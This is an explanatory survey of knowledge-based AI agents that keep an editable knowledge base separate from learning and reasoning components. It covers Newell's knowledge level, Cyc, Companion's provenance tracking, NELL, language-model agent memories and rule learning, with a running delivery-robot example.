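# Knowledge-based agents that separate learning, model refinement and reasoning

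## What a knowledge-based agent is, and what an end-to-end learned system is

A knowledge-based agent is a program or robot that stores its knowledge about the world separately from the programs that use it. This store is called the knowledge base, and each entry in it is a statement about the world, such as a fact or a rule. People can read and change the entries. Some of the agent's components can also add or revise entries, and another uses them to answer questions or choose actions. The design goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical diagnosis program MYCIN, which reasoned from rules that a doctor could inspect one at a time.

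In an end-to-end learned system, by contrast, training adjusts the whole path from input to output at once. The system stores what it has learned about the world in numerical weights that nobody wrote and that have no obvious interpretation. Large language models come mainly from this kind of training.

People who favour a separate knowledge store often claim that it makes an agent more transparent and easier to correct, and some proposals for safer AI, including Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, rely on this kind of separation. The claim is hard to assess without knowing exactly which parts are separate and what would count as transparent or correctable.

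### TELL, ASK and one turn of the loop

LMU's *Knowledge-Based Agents*, a page of course notes, describes the knowledge base as a set of sentences with two operations. TELL adds a sentence. ASK returns whether a sentence follows from those already there, so it does more than look up entries. If someone has told the knowledge base that door A has a badge reader, and that nobody opens a door with a badge reader without a badge, ASK will return yes for "door A requires a badge", though no entry states it. Deriving such an answer may take a lot of computation.

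This description doesn't specify how the agent stores its sentences. *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) adopts this as a principle and characterizes a knowledge base by what one can ask it and tell it, regardless of its underlying structures. It also extends both operations to sentences about the knowledge base itself, so one can ask whether door C is locked and also whether the agent knows if door C is locked. An agent that can distinguish knowing the door is unlocked from not knowing whether it is locked can better decide when to go and look.

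TELL and ASK alone only let a knowledge base grow. The teaching code in *tell-ask.lisp* therefore also defines RETRACT, and correcting an agent requires a similar operation.

The running example is a delivery robot in an office building. It records whether doors are locked. Doors A and B have badge readers and door C has none. The route through A takes 2 minutes and the route through C takes 5, so A is the better choice unless it is locked.

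*Logical Agents* (Pollett, 2012) gives the standard program for a knowledge-based agent in a few lines of pseudocode. The program receives a percept (the input from the sensors) and returns an action. Between calls, it keeps the knowledge base and a counter, t, that starts at 0. Suppose t is 7 and the robot has just pushed against door A, which did not move.

1. The program turns the percept into a sentence, "at step 7, door A was locked", and TELLs it to the knowledge base.
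2. It forms a query about what to do at step 7 and ASKs. Given the entries on routes and the new entry on door A, the answer is to go through C.
3. It TELLs the knowledge base that at step 7 the robot set off for C.
4. It raises t to 8 and returns the action.

Each entry needs its step number because door A may be open at step 40, and without the numbers the two sightings would contradict each other. The robot also records its own actions, because it can interpret its sensor readings at step 8 only if it knows where it was heading. Everything specific to the building, such as its doors and corridors, is in the entries, so the same loop would run a robot in a different building with a different knowledge base.

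The loop has no step that generalizes, so after finding door A locked on a hundred evenings, the robot has a hundred sentences about door A but no rule.

### The knowledge level and the symbol level

Allen Newell (1980) argued in *The Knowledge Level* that the sentences in the robot's store and what the robot knows belong to two different descriptions of the same machine. Computer scientists were used to describing computers at several levels, from circuits up through logic to programs that manipulate symbols. In his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell proposed one more level above the program.

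A symbol-level description of an agent covers its data structures and the processes that work on them, while a knowledge-level description covers only its body, goals and knowledge. At the knowledge level, a single law governs what the agent does. Under this law, which Newell called the principle of rationality, an agent that knows one of its actions would bring about something it wants will choose that action. For example, if the robot has a parcel to deliver and knows that A is locked, we can predict at the knowledge level that it will go round by C, without knowing its program.

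Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent such that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. No finite structure can be identical with this knowledge. In his chess example, a good player can respond to any number of facts about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn now, on the next move, or if the bishop moves, and no list made beforehand will hold them all. If an agent stores logical sentences, its knowledge is everything that one could infer from those sentences together.

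No person or machine draws all the consequences of what it has stored. Newell accepted this objection and called the knowledge level a radically incomplete approximation, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour make sense only at the symbol level. If the robot has the entries it needs but runs out of time before ASK finishes, the knowledge level predicts the wrong action.

Newell's definition does not require a knowledge base, so it can also apply to trained systems. A robot that has learned by trial and error to go round by C every evening behaves as though it knew that A is locked then, and an observer may say that it knows this. The two kinds of system differ at the symbol level, where a knowledge-based agent has a structure that a person can find, read and alter, and an end-to-end learned system may not have one.

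An observer can also explain the same behaviour by ascribing different knowledge or goals to an agent. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich imagines an agent called Garfield who walks to the refrigerator and eats everything inside. Garfield may be hungry, he may want to weigh as much as possible, or he may believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. Each explanation makes his behaviour rational, and the observer picks the one that seems most plausible. If Garfield holds two contradictory beliefs, only one of them will drive his action, so the observer will ascribe consistent knowledge to him, whereas someone who could inspect his knowledge store would find both beliefs.

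### Who writes to the knowledge base

*Acting with Reasoning*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, divides an agent into an offline and an online part. Offline, before the agent has to act, a learner builds the knowledge base from prior knowledge and past experience. Online, the agent uses the knowledge base with its observations, goals and abilities to choose an action, and adds what it finds out to the knowledge base. The knowledge base is the agent's long-term memory, while its belief state is a short-term model of its current surroundings. For example, the robot's knowledge base includes the fact that door A has a badge reader, and its belief state includes the fact that it is standing in front of door A with a parcel.

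Poole and Mackworth also use a delivery robot as an example. Its designers can give it general goals in advance, such as keeping the lab clean and not damaging itself, while delivery orders arrive as it works. Designers can make the online computation faster by tuning the knowledge base to particular goals, but they often can't do this when the goals arrive only at run time.

In the textbook's third edition, *Designing Agents* (artint.info) defines knowledge broadly, allowing it to take the form of logic, a probabilistic model or a neural network. A network trained offline and then frozen could serve as the "knowledge base" in the textbook's diagram. The claims about transparency depend on a narrower sense of the term, a store whose entries people can read and edit, and this report uses that sense from here on.

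Poole and Mackworth's "learner" also covers several jobs that are better kept apart. The field has no settled names for these jobs, so this report uses the following labels for convenience. An analyzer is any component that examines observations or existing entries and proposes changes to the knowledge base. Learners and thinkers are the two kinds of analyzer. The reasoner is the component that uses the entries.

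| Component | What it reads | What it writes | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Observations, with stored entries to help interpret them | New entries | "At step 7, door A was locked" |
| Thinker | Entries already stored | Generalized, split, shortened or reconciled entries | A rule about doors with badge readers |
| Reasoner | Entries, the current situation, and a question or goal | An answer or an action | Take the route through C |

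Other authors use different terms or divisions. Expert systems researchers call the reasoner an inference engine. The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* takes one kind of model at a time and covers acting, planning and learning with it.

A thinker sees no new observations, so one might ask whether it adds anything. Dietterich's test for this compares descriptions of what a system knows, given unlimited computing time, at two different times. The system has learned at the knowledge level if the descriptions differ, but not if it has only become faster. By this standard, a database in Prolog, a logic programming language, learns whenever somebody types in a new fact, although few people would call that learning.

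A program that judges whether one object can safely go on top of another fails the test. It starts with a correct but slow theory. From a training example, it derives the shortcut that x can go on y if the volume of x times its density is less than the volume of y times its density. The program now answers faster, but with unlimited time it would have given the same answers without the shortcut.

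Thinkers fall on both sides of Dietterich's distinction. A thinker that compiles a shortcut from stored rules only saves time, and the shortcut is exactly as good as those rules. A thinker that generalizes from sightings of doors A and B to every door with a badge reader adds a claim that may be false even if the stored entries are true. Anyone who later corrects the agent has to treat the two results differently, because the generalization needs evidence of its own.

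A military design makes roughly this division. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) describes a NATO research group's reference architecture for software agents that would defend networks where no human specialist can step in fast enough. Two functions share the job of improving the agent's knowledge. The first, Learning, takes in feedback on how the agent has been running and what its actions achieved, compares those achievements with the agent's goals, and produces propositions. The second, Knowledge improvement, merges those propositions with the agent's current knowledge.

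Learning takes a series of episodes as its data. In one example, the agent checks the integrity of the file system, finds an unexpected file, deletes it and sees that it is gone. It then still observes traffic from the enemy's command-and-control system, and the episode ends with a reward value. From such episodes, Learning could build a model of the world's dynamics, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state or a probability distribution over next states. The component that selects actions would then use this model.

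These components don't exactly match the learner and thinker, because Knowledge improvement works on the output of Learning, while a thinker can work on old entries when nothing new has come in. Theron and colleagues also leave open whether the episodes would be used for case-based reasoning, which compares a new problem with stored past ones, or for deep learning, in which case much of the resulting "knowledge" would be stored in weights. They call the architecture a preliminary proposal whose feasibility nobody has yet evaluated, so it shows one way engineers have separated these functions but provides no evidence that separating them this way helps.

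### Training the whole path

An image recognition network trained end to end takes pixels as input and outputs a label such as "cat". As artint.info describes it, many layers of features in between combine the pixels into lines and textures. The network learns these features from data, and nothing in the training requires them to be interpretable. The label has a meaning because people trained the network to produce it. The features in between are typically much harder to interpret than the pixels or the label.

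Now consider a robot trained end to end on route outcomes. Its input is a destination and whatever its camera and clock report, and its output is a choice of route. After each trip, training shifts the weights so that choices that led to quick deliveries become more likely. In the smallest possible version there is no network, only an estimate of the minutes each route takes, which the robot updates after every trip:

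new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (minutes taken − old estimate)

After many ordinary trips, the estimates are 2 minutes for A and 5 for C. Then four trips in a row through A take 12 minutes each. The estimate for A rises to 3, then 3.9, 4.7 and 5.4, and on the fifth trip the robot goes through C. The switch is sensible, but the system keeps only the 5.4 from those four trips, with no record of whether the cause was a lock, a crowd or a wet floor. A larger system that also took in the time of day could learn to avoid A only in the evening, but it would still have no place to store the fact that A was locked.

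The knowledge-based robot, after its encounter at step 7, has entries such as these:

- Door A has a badge reader. Door B has a badge reader. Door C has no badge reader.
- The route through A takes 2 minutes. The route through C takes 5 minutes.
- At step 7, door A was locked (source: the robot pushed it and it did not move).

The robot with two estimates is model-free. A model-free agent learns which action to take, or how good each action is, but has no component that predicts what an action will lead to. A model-based agent has such a component, called a world model, and chooses by working out what would follow from each option. O'Reilly's *Agents That Plan* describes reactive agents, which are close to model-free agents. Their designers, learning or evolution have already selected their actions, so they use more memory but do very little computation when they act.

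A model-based system need not have a knowledge base, and a model-free system can be readable. Anyone can read the two model-free estimates above, although they include no reasons. A neural network that predicts what the camera will show after the robot turns left is a world model, but its weights are as opaque as any other network's. The knowledge-based robot counts as model-based because it can use its entries to work out what will happen if it tries a locked door.

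Real systems are very often mixtures of the two. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, combines a trained network with a search that applies the exact rules of the game. The knowledge-based robot would probably be a mixture too, since today a trained network would likely turn its camera image into the sentence "door A is locked". It is therefore more useful to ask which of a machine's knowledge is stored in entries and which in weights than to ask which kind of system it is.

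### Transparency and correctability as things to measure

Transparency is how far a person can find out what a system represents as true, and which of those representations produced a given output. An experimenter can test the first part by giving people access to the robot's stored contents, asking them to predict its route in situations they have not seen, and counting how often they are right. To test the second, the experimenter can ask them to name the entry behind a particular choice, then delete that entry and run the robot again. If the robot still goes through C, they either named the wrong entry or missed a second one that was enough on its own to produce that choice.

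Readable entries do not guarantee a good score. Dietterich reminds programmers of what Drew McDermott called the "pretend it's English" problem. A reader may assume that a data structure labelled LOCKED means locked, but its meaning depends on what the programs do with it. Poole and Mackworth give a simpler example in *Design Time and Offline Computation*, another section of their textbook. An agent may know that it is in state 57, but a person can't tell what that means without an ontology, a specification of what the symbols refer to.

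Correctability is how far a person can change one belief so that everything depending on it changes and nothing else does. To test it, an evaluator lists which outputs should change and which should stay the same before touching the system, then makes the correction and scores each list separately. Both scores are needed because a system that ignores every correction gets full marks on the second list. The textbook's third edition includes similar criteria for a good representation, which should be easy to check against the world and should need only a small change when the task changes slightly. A badly organized knowledge base can fail to meet these design aims.

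If the building's staff remove the badge reader from door A, whatever the robot had concluded about A because of the reader should change, through whatever mechanism carries a correction from one entry to the next. Its belief about B should stay the same, and so should the 2 minutes for the route through A. The sighting at step 7 should also stay, since door A really was locked then. Neither definition mentions a knowledge base, and one can also list what should change and what should stay for the robot trained on route outcomes. In its smallest version, though, that robot has no belief about a badge reader to edit. The nearest thing is the estimate of 5.4 minutes, and resetting it to 2 would also erase anything the robot had learned about crowds or wet floors from the four slow trips.

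## The knowledge base: forms, records and cost

The robot's entries so far are short English sentences, but a knowledge base can hold the same knowledge in other forms. The form affects what a program can look up, how much damage errors do, and what a person can check. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates most of the common forms, and the table below adapts its ratings. Gao, Huang and colleagues describe the ratings as their own assessment, so they should not be read as measurements. The paper does not rate probabilistic causal models, so the last row is based on how those models work.

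| Form | The robot's case | Exact queries | Tolerance of noise | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical sentences and rules | For every door x, if x has a badge reader and it is evening, x is locked | High | Low | High |
| Graph with a fixed list of relations | Door A – has – badge reader | High | Low | High |
| Graph with relations in free wording | Door A – "needs a badge after hours for" – visitors | Medium | Medium | High |
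| Table | One row per door, with columns for the reader and the minutes | High, including counts and rankings | Low | High |
| Program | A function that takes the hour and returns a route | Not applicable, since one runs it | Low | Medium |
| Natural-language note | "Badge doors seem to be locked in the evening" | Low | High | High |
| Probabilistic causal model | Evening → locked, with a probability for each case | High for probabilities, given the model's numbers | High for noisy observations, low for a wrong arrow | High for the arrows, low for large sets of numbers |

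Noise here means duplicates, gaps, errors and inconsistent wording. If one row of the table is labelled "A" and another "door A", a program that counts the doors with badge readers will return three when the building has two. It counts the rows correctly, but two of them describe the same door. A person reading notes would hardly notice the difference in labels, but nobody can reliably count the doors from a thousand pages of notes.

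A probabilistic causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and probabilities. Suppose 30% of the robot's trips are in the evening, and door A is locked on 90% of evening trips and 10% of the others. If the robot finds A locked, the probability that it is evening is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 79%. If a technician locks the door to test the robot, regardless of the hour, the probability stays at 30%, because locking a door does not make it evening. A program can treat these cases differently only because the arrow runs from the hour to the lock. Such models get harder to read as they grow, since an effect with n yes-or-no causes may need 2ⁿ probabilities, or 1,024 for ten causes.

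No single form is best for all knowledge. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping each piece of knowledge in its original form and recording which pieces refer to the same thing, because converting everything into one graph would lose details such as the units in a table or the preconditions of a program.

### Vectors can be replaceable without being readable

Some systems store knowledge as vectors, long lists of numbers that a trained network computes from text. In KBLaM, which Gao and colleagues survey, each fact becomes a pair of vectors, a key and a value. The language model compares what it is processing with the keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. The pairs are stored outside the model's weights, so an engineer can add a pair for a new door or delete the pair for an old one without retraining the model. KBLaM attached more than 10,000 facts to a model with 8 billion parameters,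 and a later system, AtlasKV, extended the idea to about a billion facts.

Suppose the pair for door A encodes "locked in the evening" but should encode "locked at weekends". No single number in the list stands for the evening, so nobody can make the change by hand. An engineer has to edit the original sentence and recompute the vectors, which is impossible if nobody kept the sentence. Gao and colleagues therefore do not count such a store as explicit knowledge, although they consider it a promising middle ground. Many ordinary search systems avoid the problem by using vectors only as an index to stored text, which people can still read.

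### Five fields for an entry

Entries also need more than readable wording. "Doors with badge readers are locked" is clear, but a robot that relies on it at noon will take an unnecessary detour. Gao and colleagues propose giving every entry five fields, written κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ). Suppose the robot has found door A locked on 100 evenings and door B on 12, and a thinker has generalized from these observations.

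| Field | The door rule | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content (c) | A door with a badge reader is locked | There is nothing to use |
| Form (f) | Logical rule | A program cannot tell whether to run the entry, search it or reason with it |
| Conditions (C) | This building, after 18:00; exception: door B while the cleaners are in | The robot applies the rule at noon, or in another building |
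| Provenance (π) | Generalized by the thinker from entries 7 to 118, the robot's own sightings | Nobody can audit the rule, or find it when the sightings turn out to be wrong |
| Status (ρ) | Inferred; not yet checked on a third door; version 1 | The robot treats a guess as an observation |

People often leave out conditions and provenance, according to Gao and colleagues. Conditions should also include any dependence on a particular model or tool. If the robot's arm is too weak to push door B, its entry "door B is locked" may only reflect the arm's weakness, and a later robot with a stronger arm should not inherit it.

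The status field should count independent sources rather than mentions, so that ten copies of one report are not counted as ten pieces of support. The door rule's 112 sightings cover only two doors, so supporting a claim about badge doors in general would require observing more doors, rather than the same two on more evenings. A record can also have every field filled in and still be wrong, for example if a program merges two entries and drops the exception about the cleaners.

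Gao and colleagues claim that explicit knowledge has six properties that knowledge in a network's weights lacks or has only weakly:

- it is inspectable, because a person or program can read it;
- it is editable, because one can correct a single unit without retraining a model;
- it is composable, because units can join into longer chains of reasoning;
- it is transmissible to another agent, a newer model or a human;
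- it is verifiable against new data;
- it is attributable, because it can carry its provenance.

These claims come from a position paper, which argues for a research programme and does not test them experimentally. Some are nearly true by definition. Gao and colleagues call knowledge explicit when one can read, cite and revise it directly, so the claim that explicit knowledge is inspectable and editable adds little. Evidence is needed to show whether an agent gains anything from such a store and whether its answers depend on the store.

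They propose a test that compares two agents built on the same model and given the same budget. One agent would have a processed knowledge store, and the other would have only the raw records, a search tool and the ability to run code. They expect the store's benefit to appear in reuse across tasks, in corrections that reach dependent conclusions, and in transfer to agents built on other models. They do not predict that the store will always give more accurate answers to single questions.

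### Cyc

The best-known attempt to fill a knowledge base by hand is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began in 1984. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains that a program needs common sense to understand text, but would have to understand text to pick up common sense by reading. His solution was for people to write the first million entries, after which Cyc would begin, in the mid-1990s, to collect more through language understanding and machine learning.

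The entries were mostly facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how the staff found them. They took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. So someone had to enter that horses have heads and that barns have roofs.

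Before entering a fact, the staff made it as general as they could while keeping it true in normal cases. For example, "different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". This greatly reduced the number of rules they had to write. Telling 10,000 kinds of living things apart pair by pair would have taken on the order of a hundred million rules. Instead, the staff had Cyc use the standard biological classification and wrote one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

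General rules soon contradict each other. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but in total darkness they can't see anything. Lenat's team first tried to strip the entries of their context and put them in one pool. Later they tagged each entry with the contexts, or microtheories, in which it holds. Enough light to see by is an assumption of the everyday context, so its entry about noses does not contradict the entry about darkness. When an entry is used in a different context, any assumptions that the two contexts do not share must be added. Cyc can list several Jedi in its Star Wars context and return none in its real-world context.

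Contexts therefore serve the same purpose as the conditions field, but for many entries at once. Separating contexts takes human judgement. When a new entry appears to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who must then work out where each entry holds. Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts in 1995 and about 10,000 named ones by 2023.

The team also gave up attaching a numerical certainty to every entry, which was its first approach to status. Nobody knew the true probabilities, and the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now treats most entries as true by default and adds statements such as "entry A is less likely than entry B".

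Cyc first represented knowledge as objects with named slots, much like a simple graph. This was awkward for statements about beliefs or about other statements, so the team moved to a far more expressive logic. Reasoning in that logic is very slow, so Cyc also keeps copies of entries in specialized forms that faster programs can use.

By 1995 the project had taken about a person-century and produced roughly a million handwritten entries, or 10,000 per person-year. *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, a talk Lenat gave 35 years into the project, puts the total at 2,000 person-years, $200 million and, it seems from his slide, 24.5 million rules. That comes to about 12,000 rules per person-year and $8 per rule. These are rough figures, since the labour also went into software and applications, but they do not suggest that entries took much less work to add as the knowledge base grew. Lenat and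 Marcus report that experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output. They also say that staff still check each entry by hand, almost three decades after Cyc was supposed to begin gathering knowledge by other means.

The best evidence that the investment paid off is the reuse of Cyc's existing knowledge. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, added about 120,000 pieces of knowledge for a system that selected patients for clinical trials at the Cleveland Clinic. In his talk, Lenat cites this as proof that Cyc already contained 99.5% of the knowledge the job required. That figure seems to count every rule in Cyc as required, since 120,000 is about 0.5% of Cyc's 24.5 million rules. Lenat also gives a more informative figure, that about 95% of the entries Cyc used in two sample pieces of reasoning from the application were years old.

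Common sense could also help in other business uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing by combining an organizational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with the common-sense rule that people who sit together know each other. The company still had to interview experts and go through documents for each new application.

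Lenat and Marcus present Cyc as a source of auditable reasoning, but concede that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it is often too slow, and that it handles language less well than chatbots. They recommend combining it with language models. In *Cyc*, Liu calls the project a failure that never reached intellectual maturity, finds no evidence of general intelligence, and says that the company's secrecy made matters worse. *Obituary for Cyc*, a 2025 post that quotes the opening of Liu's essay, adds that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came.

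The two sides are mostly judging different things. Cyc's makers can point to useful applications with reasoning that a person can follow, though the figures for these come from the makers themselves. Liu measures Cyc against its original goal, a machine that would go on to learn by itself, and the makers' account of continued hand-checking supports him on this point. Cyc's history shows that readable knowledge takes a lot of work when people have to write it, not that it is useless. Gao and colleagues reply that programs can now extract entries, which moves much of the work from writing entries to checking them.

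### Provenance in Companion

Companion is a cognitive architecture, a general design for programs that reason and learn across many tasks. Nakos and Forbus (2025) explain in *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture* how it manages a knowledge base descended from a public version of Cyc, with over 700,000 facts in 1,300 microtheories, or contexts. These are stricter than Cyc's defaults, because each microtheory inherits every fact from the ones above it and cannot override any of them. If the door rule were in a microtheory for the whole building, a narrower one for door B could not make an exception for the cleaners.

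Developers write the facts in text files and load them into the knowledge base. Until recently, a fact lost all trace of its file once it was loaded. This made corrections risky, because a developer who removed the old version of a file could also remove facts that other files still supported. Companion now tags each fact with a provenance event, which records the source and the time. Nakos and Forbus illustrate this with placeholder facts, but it works the same way for doors:

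1. A guard's list supplies three facts: door A has a badge reader, door A sticks in winter, and door B has a badge reader. A floor plan also supplies the fact about door B. Each file has its own provenance event.
2. The guard edits the list, keeping only the badge reader on door A and adding one on a new door, D. Loading the new list creates a new event, which supports these two facts.
3. The program recognizes the new event as an update of the same file and retracts the old event.
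4. It then checks every fact that the old event supported. The reader on A stays because it is on the new list, and the reader on B stays because of the floor plan. Nothing supports the entry about winter any more, so the program deletes it.

The method prevents accidental losses, but a deletion only withdraws one source's support and does not count as a denial. If the guard removes door B from the list because its reader is gone, the robot will still believe the floor plan.

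A fact's provenance can also have more than one link, as when a file records that a user said something. Retracting either link makes the fact a candidate for deletion. SocialBot, a Companion program that answers questions about a university department on Microsoft Teams, scrapes the department's events page every night. Each scrape replaces the previous one for the same week, so that old event listings do not remain. Another component, the Archivist, passes newly learned facts between SocialBot's parallel agents and saves them for future versions.

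Nakos and Forbus use "knowledge autonomy" to mean that a Companion can acquire and organize knowledge on its own, which they present as a goal they have not yet reached. Most of what SocialBot learns from its users is their food preferences, their interests and what they are willing to share. A Companion still needs conventions for where to put learned facts, ways to judge their quality and how long they stay true, and a model of which sources to trust. It also keeps no record of deletions, so nobody can look up when it dropped a mistaken fact.

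### The notes that language-model agents keep

A language model agent loses the contents of its context window when a session ends, so many agents keep a memory outside the model. Gao and colleagues describe several designs. Mem0 extracts important facts from conversations and merges them, while A-Mem keeps linked notes and Zep keeps a graph that tracks time. Other systems store working pieces of code, or advice drawn from past successes and failures. In later sessions, the agent retrieves some of this material and adds it to the model's context.

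A memory made of text that people can open and edit is a knowledge base in the sense used here, though usually one with incomplete records. Suppose a language-model agent controlled the delivery robot and wrote itself this note: "Door A locked again. Use C in the evening." The note has content, and its form is plain text. It includes part of a condition, the evening, but leaves out the building and whether weekends count. It has no provenance, so a later reader can't tell whether the robot pushed the door or a passer-by said it was locked. It also has no status to show whether "use C in the evening" is a tested rule or a guess after two bad trips.

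Gao and colleagues find the same gaps across the field. Agent memories rarely keep explicit conditions, exceptions, counts of independent sources or links to the evidence, and agents usually store advice about strategy as unvalidated free text. Zep's record of time is a partial exception. Missing conditions can also inconvenience users. If someone asks not to get work reminders in the evening, and the agent shortens this to "dislikes talking about work", the user can easily read and edit the note, but first has to discover that it exists.

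## Learners: how observations become entries

A complete learner proposes candidate entries, scores each one against the observations, and adds it to the knowledge base or rejects it. A language-model agent that writes itself a note after every trip proposes entries without checking them. Learners differ mainly in where their candidates come from and how strictly they decide which to admit.

Learners also differ in what triggers them. *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue* (Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane, 2023) describes agents that start learning when they fail to interpret an input. Suppose such an agent reads a sentence defining systemic sclerosis and has dictionary entries for every word except "systemic" and "sclerosis". It creates one skeleton entry for "systemic" and two for "sclerosis", since a noun can refer to an object or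 an event. It tags each entry with a question mark, which serves as a status field showing that it is still learning the word. Further analysis suggests that the two words form a single name, so the agent replaces the skeletons with one entry for a kind of autoimmune disease, which inherits whatever the knowledge base already holds about such diseases. Designers can also have a person validate the finished entry.

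### Scoring a candidate

An agent can usually store a single sighting as it stands. A rule also covers cases that nobody has observed, so the learner has to weigh it against other explanations. A standard score for this is

P(T|D) ∝ P(D|T) · 2^(−L(T))

Here T is a theory (a candidate rule or set of rules), D is the data the agent has observed, and P(D|T) is the probability the theory gives to that data. L(T) is the number of bits needed to write the theory down in some chosen language, and each extra bit halves the theory's starting probability. The score favours short theories that fit the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this score for the world model of its Scientist AI.

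Suppose the robot has visited doors A and B only at 17:30, when it found them open, and at 18:30, when it found them locked. The theory "no pattern" is 4 bits long and gives each observation a probability of 0.5. The theory "doors lock at 18:00" is 10 bits long and gives each observation that fits it a probability of 0.95, leaving 0.05 for surprises such as a faulty lock. Because the second theory is 6 bits longer, its odds relative to "no pattern" start at 1 to 64. Each visit that fits it multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9.

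| Consistent visits | Odds for the rule against "no pattern" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 64 |
| 6 | 0.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 12 | 35 to 1 |

The rule takes the lead at the seventh visit and is far ahead after twelve visits to the two doors, but those visits do not determine the exact locking time. "Doors lock at 17:50" and "doors lock at 18:20" give every visit the same probability as the rule does. The learner would choose 18:00 only because a round hour takes fewer bits to write. The evidence supports the weaker entry "doors lock at some time between 17:30 and 18:30", and a visit at 18:10 would narrow that range.

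The odds also depend on the language. If the robot's designers had included a ready-made term for evening locking, the rule might take 7 bits to write instead of 10, and the odds would turn in its favor at the fourth visit. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose the language.

More seriously, the calculation treats each visit as separate evidence. If a jammed bolt kept door A shut for a week, seven evening visits would all reflect one fault, so the learner should multiply the odds only for independent observations. A visit that contradicts the rule divides the odds by ten, from 35 to 3.5, and may prompt a thinker to revise the rule.

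No learner can score every possible theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate this calculation, but researchers have tried such methods only on theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. Most working learners use a simpler test, such as an exact fit to the data or a confidence threshold.

### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming is the classic way of learning rules that people can read. The learner starts with background facts and a set of statements labeled as positive or negative examples. It searches for rules that, together with the background facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

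Suppose the robot also finds door C open at 18:30. Its positive examples are that A and B are locked at 18:30. Its negative examples are that C is locked at 18:30 and that A is locked at 17:30. The background facts include which doors have badge readers.

1. The learner tries "every door is locked". This implies both negative examples, so it needs a condition.
2. It tries "every door with a badge reader is locked". This no longer covers C, but still wrongly implies that A is locked at 17:30.
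3. It adds "in the evening". The rule now implies both positive examples and neither negative one.

Four examples were enough here because the background facts already included badge readers. If nobody had recorded the readers, a basic system could not have used them in a rule. More background facts make more rules possible but lengthen the search. With 20 possible conditions, there are 1,140 ways to choose three, and with 200 there are about 1.3 million.

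Strict consistency also makes this method fragile. If a faulty sensor reports C as locked, the correct rule fails to cover a supposed positive example, and a strict learner rejects that rule. Practical systems therefore allow some misses, so they again need a score.

### NELL: reading the web for years

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, took its observations from web pages. Carlson and colleagues started it in 2010 to run continuously, adding to its knowledge base and getting better at reading as it went. *Efficient Inference and Learning in a Large Knowledge Base* (2014) lists its inputs as hundreds of categories such as "athlete" and "beverage", relations such as which athlete plays which sport, 10 to 20 correct examples of each, and 500 million web pages. NELL could also send 100,000 queries a day to Google.

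Several of NELL's components proposed entries. According to *NELL2RDF* (2018), one used the form of words and might learn that names ending in "burg" are often cities. Others used the phrases around a name or the layout of a web page. A rule learner, similar to inductive logic programming, inferred if-then rules from what NELL already held. A proposed entry remained a candidate until its confidence reached 0.9, when NELL promoted it to a belief.

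NELL then retrained its components on the promoted beliefs. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes this feedback loop as the central element of the design. The loop let a few examples grow into a large knowledge base, but it could also amplify errors. Suppose NELL takes the surname Rosenburg for a city. Phrases that often surround the name, such as "argued that", then count as signs of a city, and the component that reads phrases proposes other surnames as cities. As these pass the threshold, they strengthen the wrong pattern. This gradual change in what a category covers is called semantic drift.

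Using several components protects against errors that only one of them makes, but the components all retrain on the same beliefs and can come to share a mistake. A confidence of 0.9 then reflects how much the components agree, and the system's accuracy may be lower than that.

People therefore corrected wrong patterns and statements from time to time, and one component loaded their edits from spreadsheets. A small, brief and preliminary experiment with a later system suggests why it helps to do this early. *BeliefBank* (2021) adds a store of beliefs to a language model that answers questions. After the first 10% of the questions, a person corrected all the bad beliefs in the store, which took little work because there were only about six on average. By the end, the system's consistency and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had each risen by 2 percentage points beyond the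 direct effect of the corrected beliefs.

### Language models that write the world model as code

A language model can propose much richer candidates than a search through combinations of conditions. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), GPT-4 writes the agent's world model as a Python program. One function predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and another predicts the reward. The state is a list of objects with named properties, such as a door's position, whether it is open and whether it is locked.

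1. The agent tries random actions, at least ten of them, and records what happens.
2. GPT-4 receives a sample of these records and writes a program to explain them.
3. The system runs the program on all the records. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives some of the failures and revises the code.
4. Once a program reproduces every record, the agent plans with it. If a later observation contradicts it, the revisions start again.

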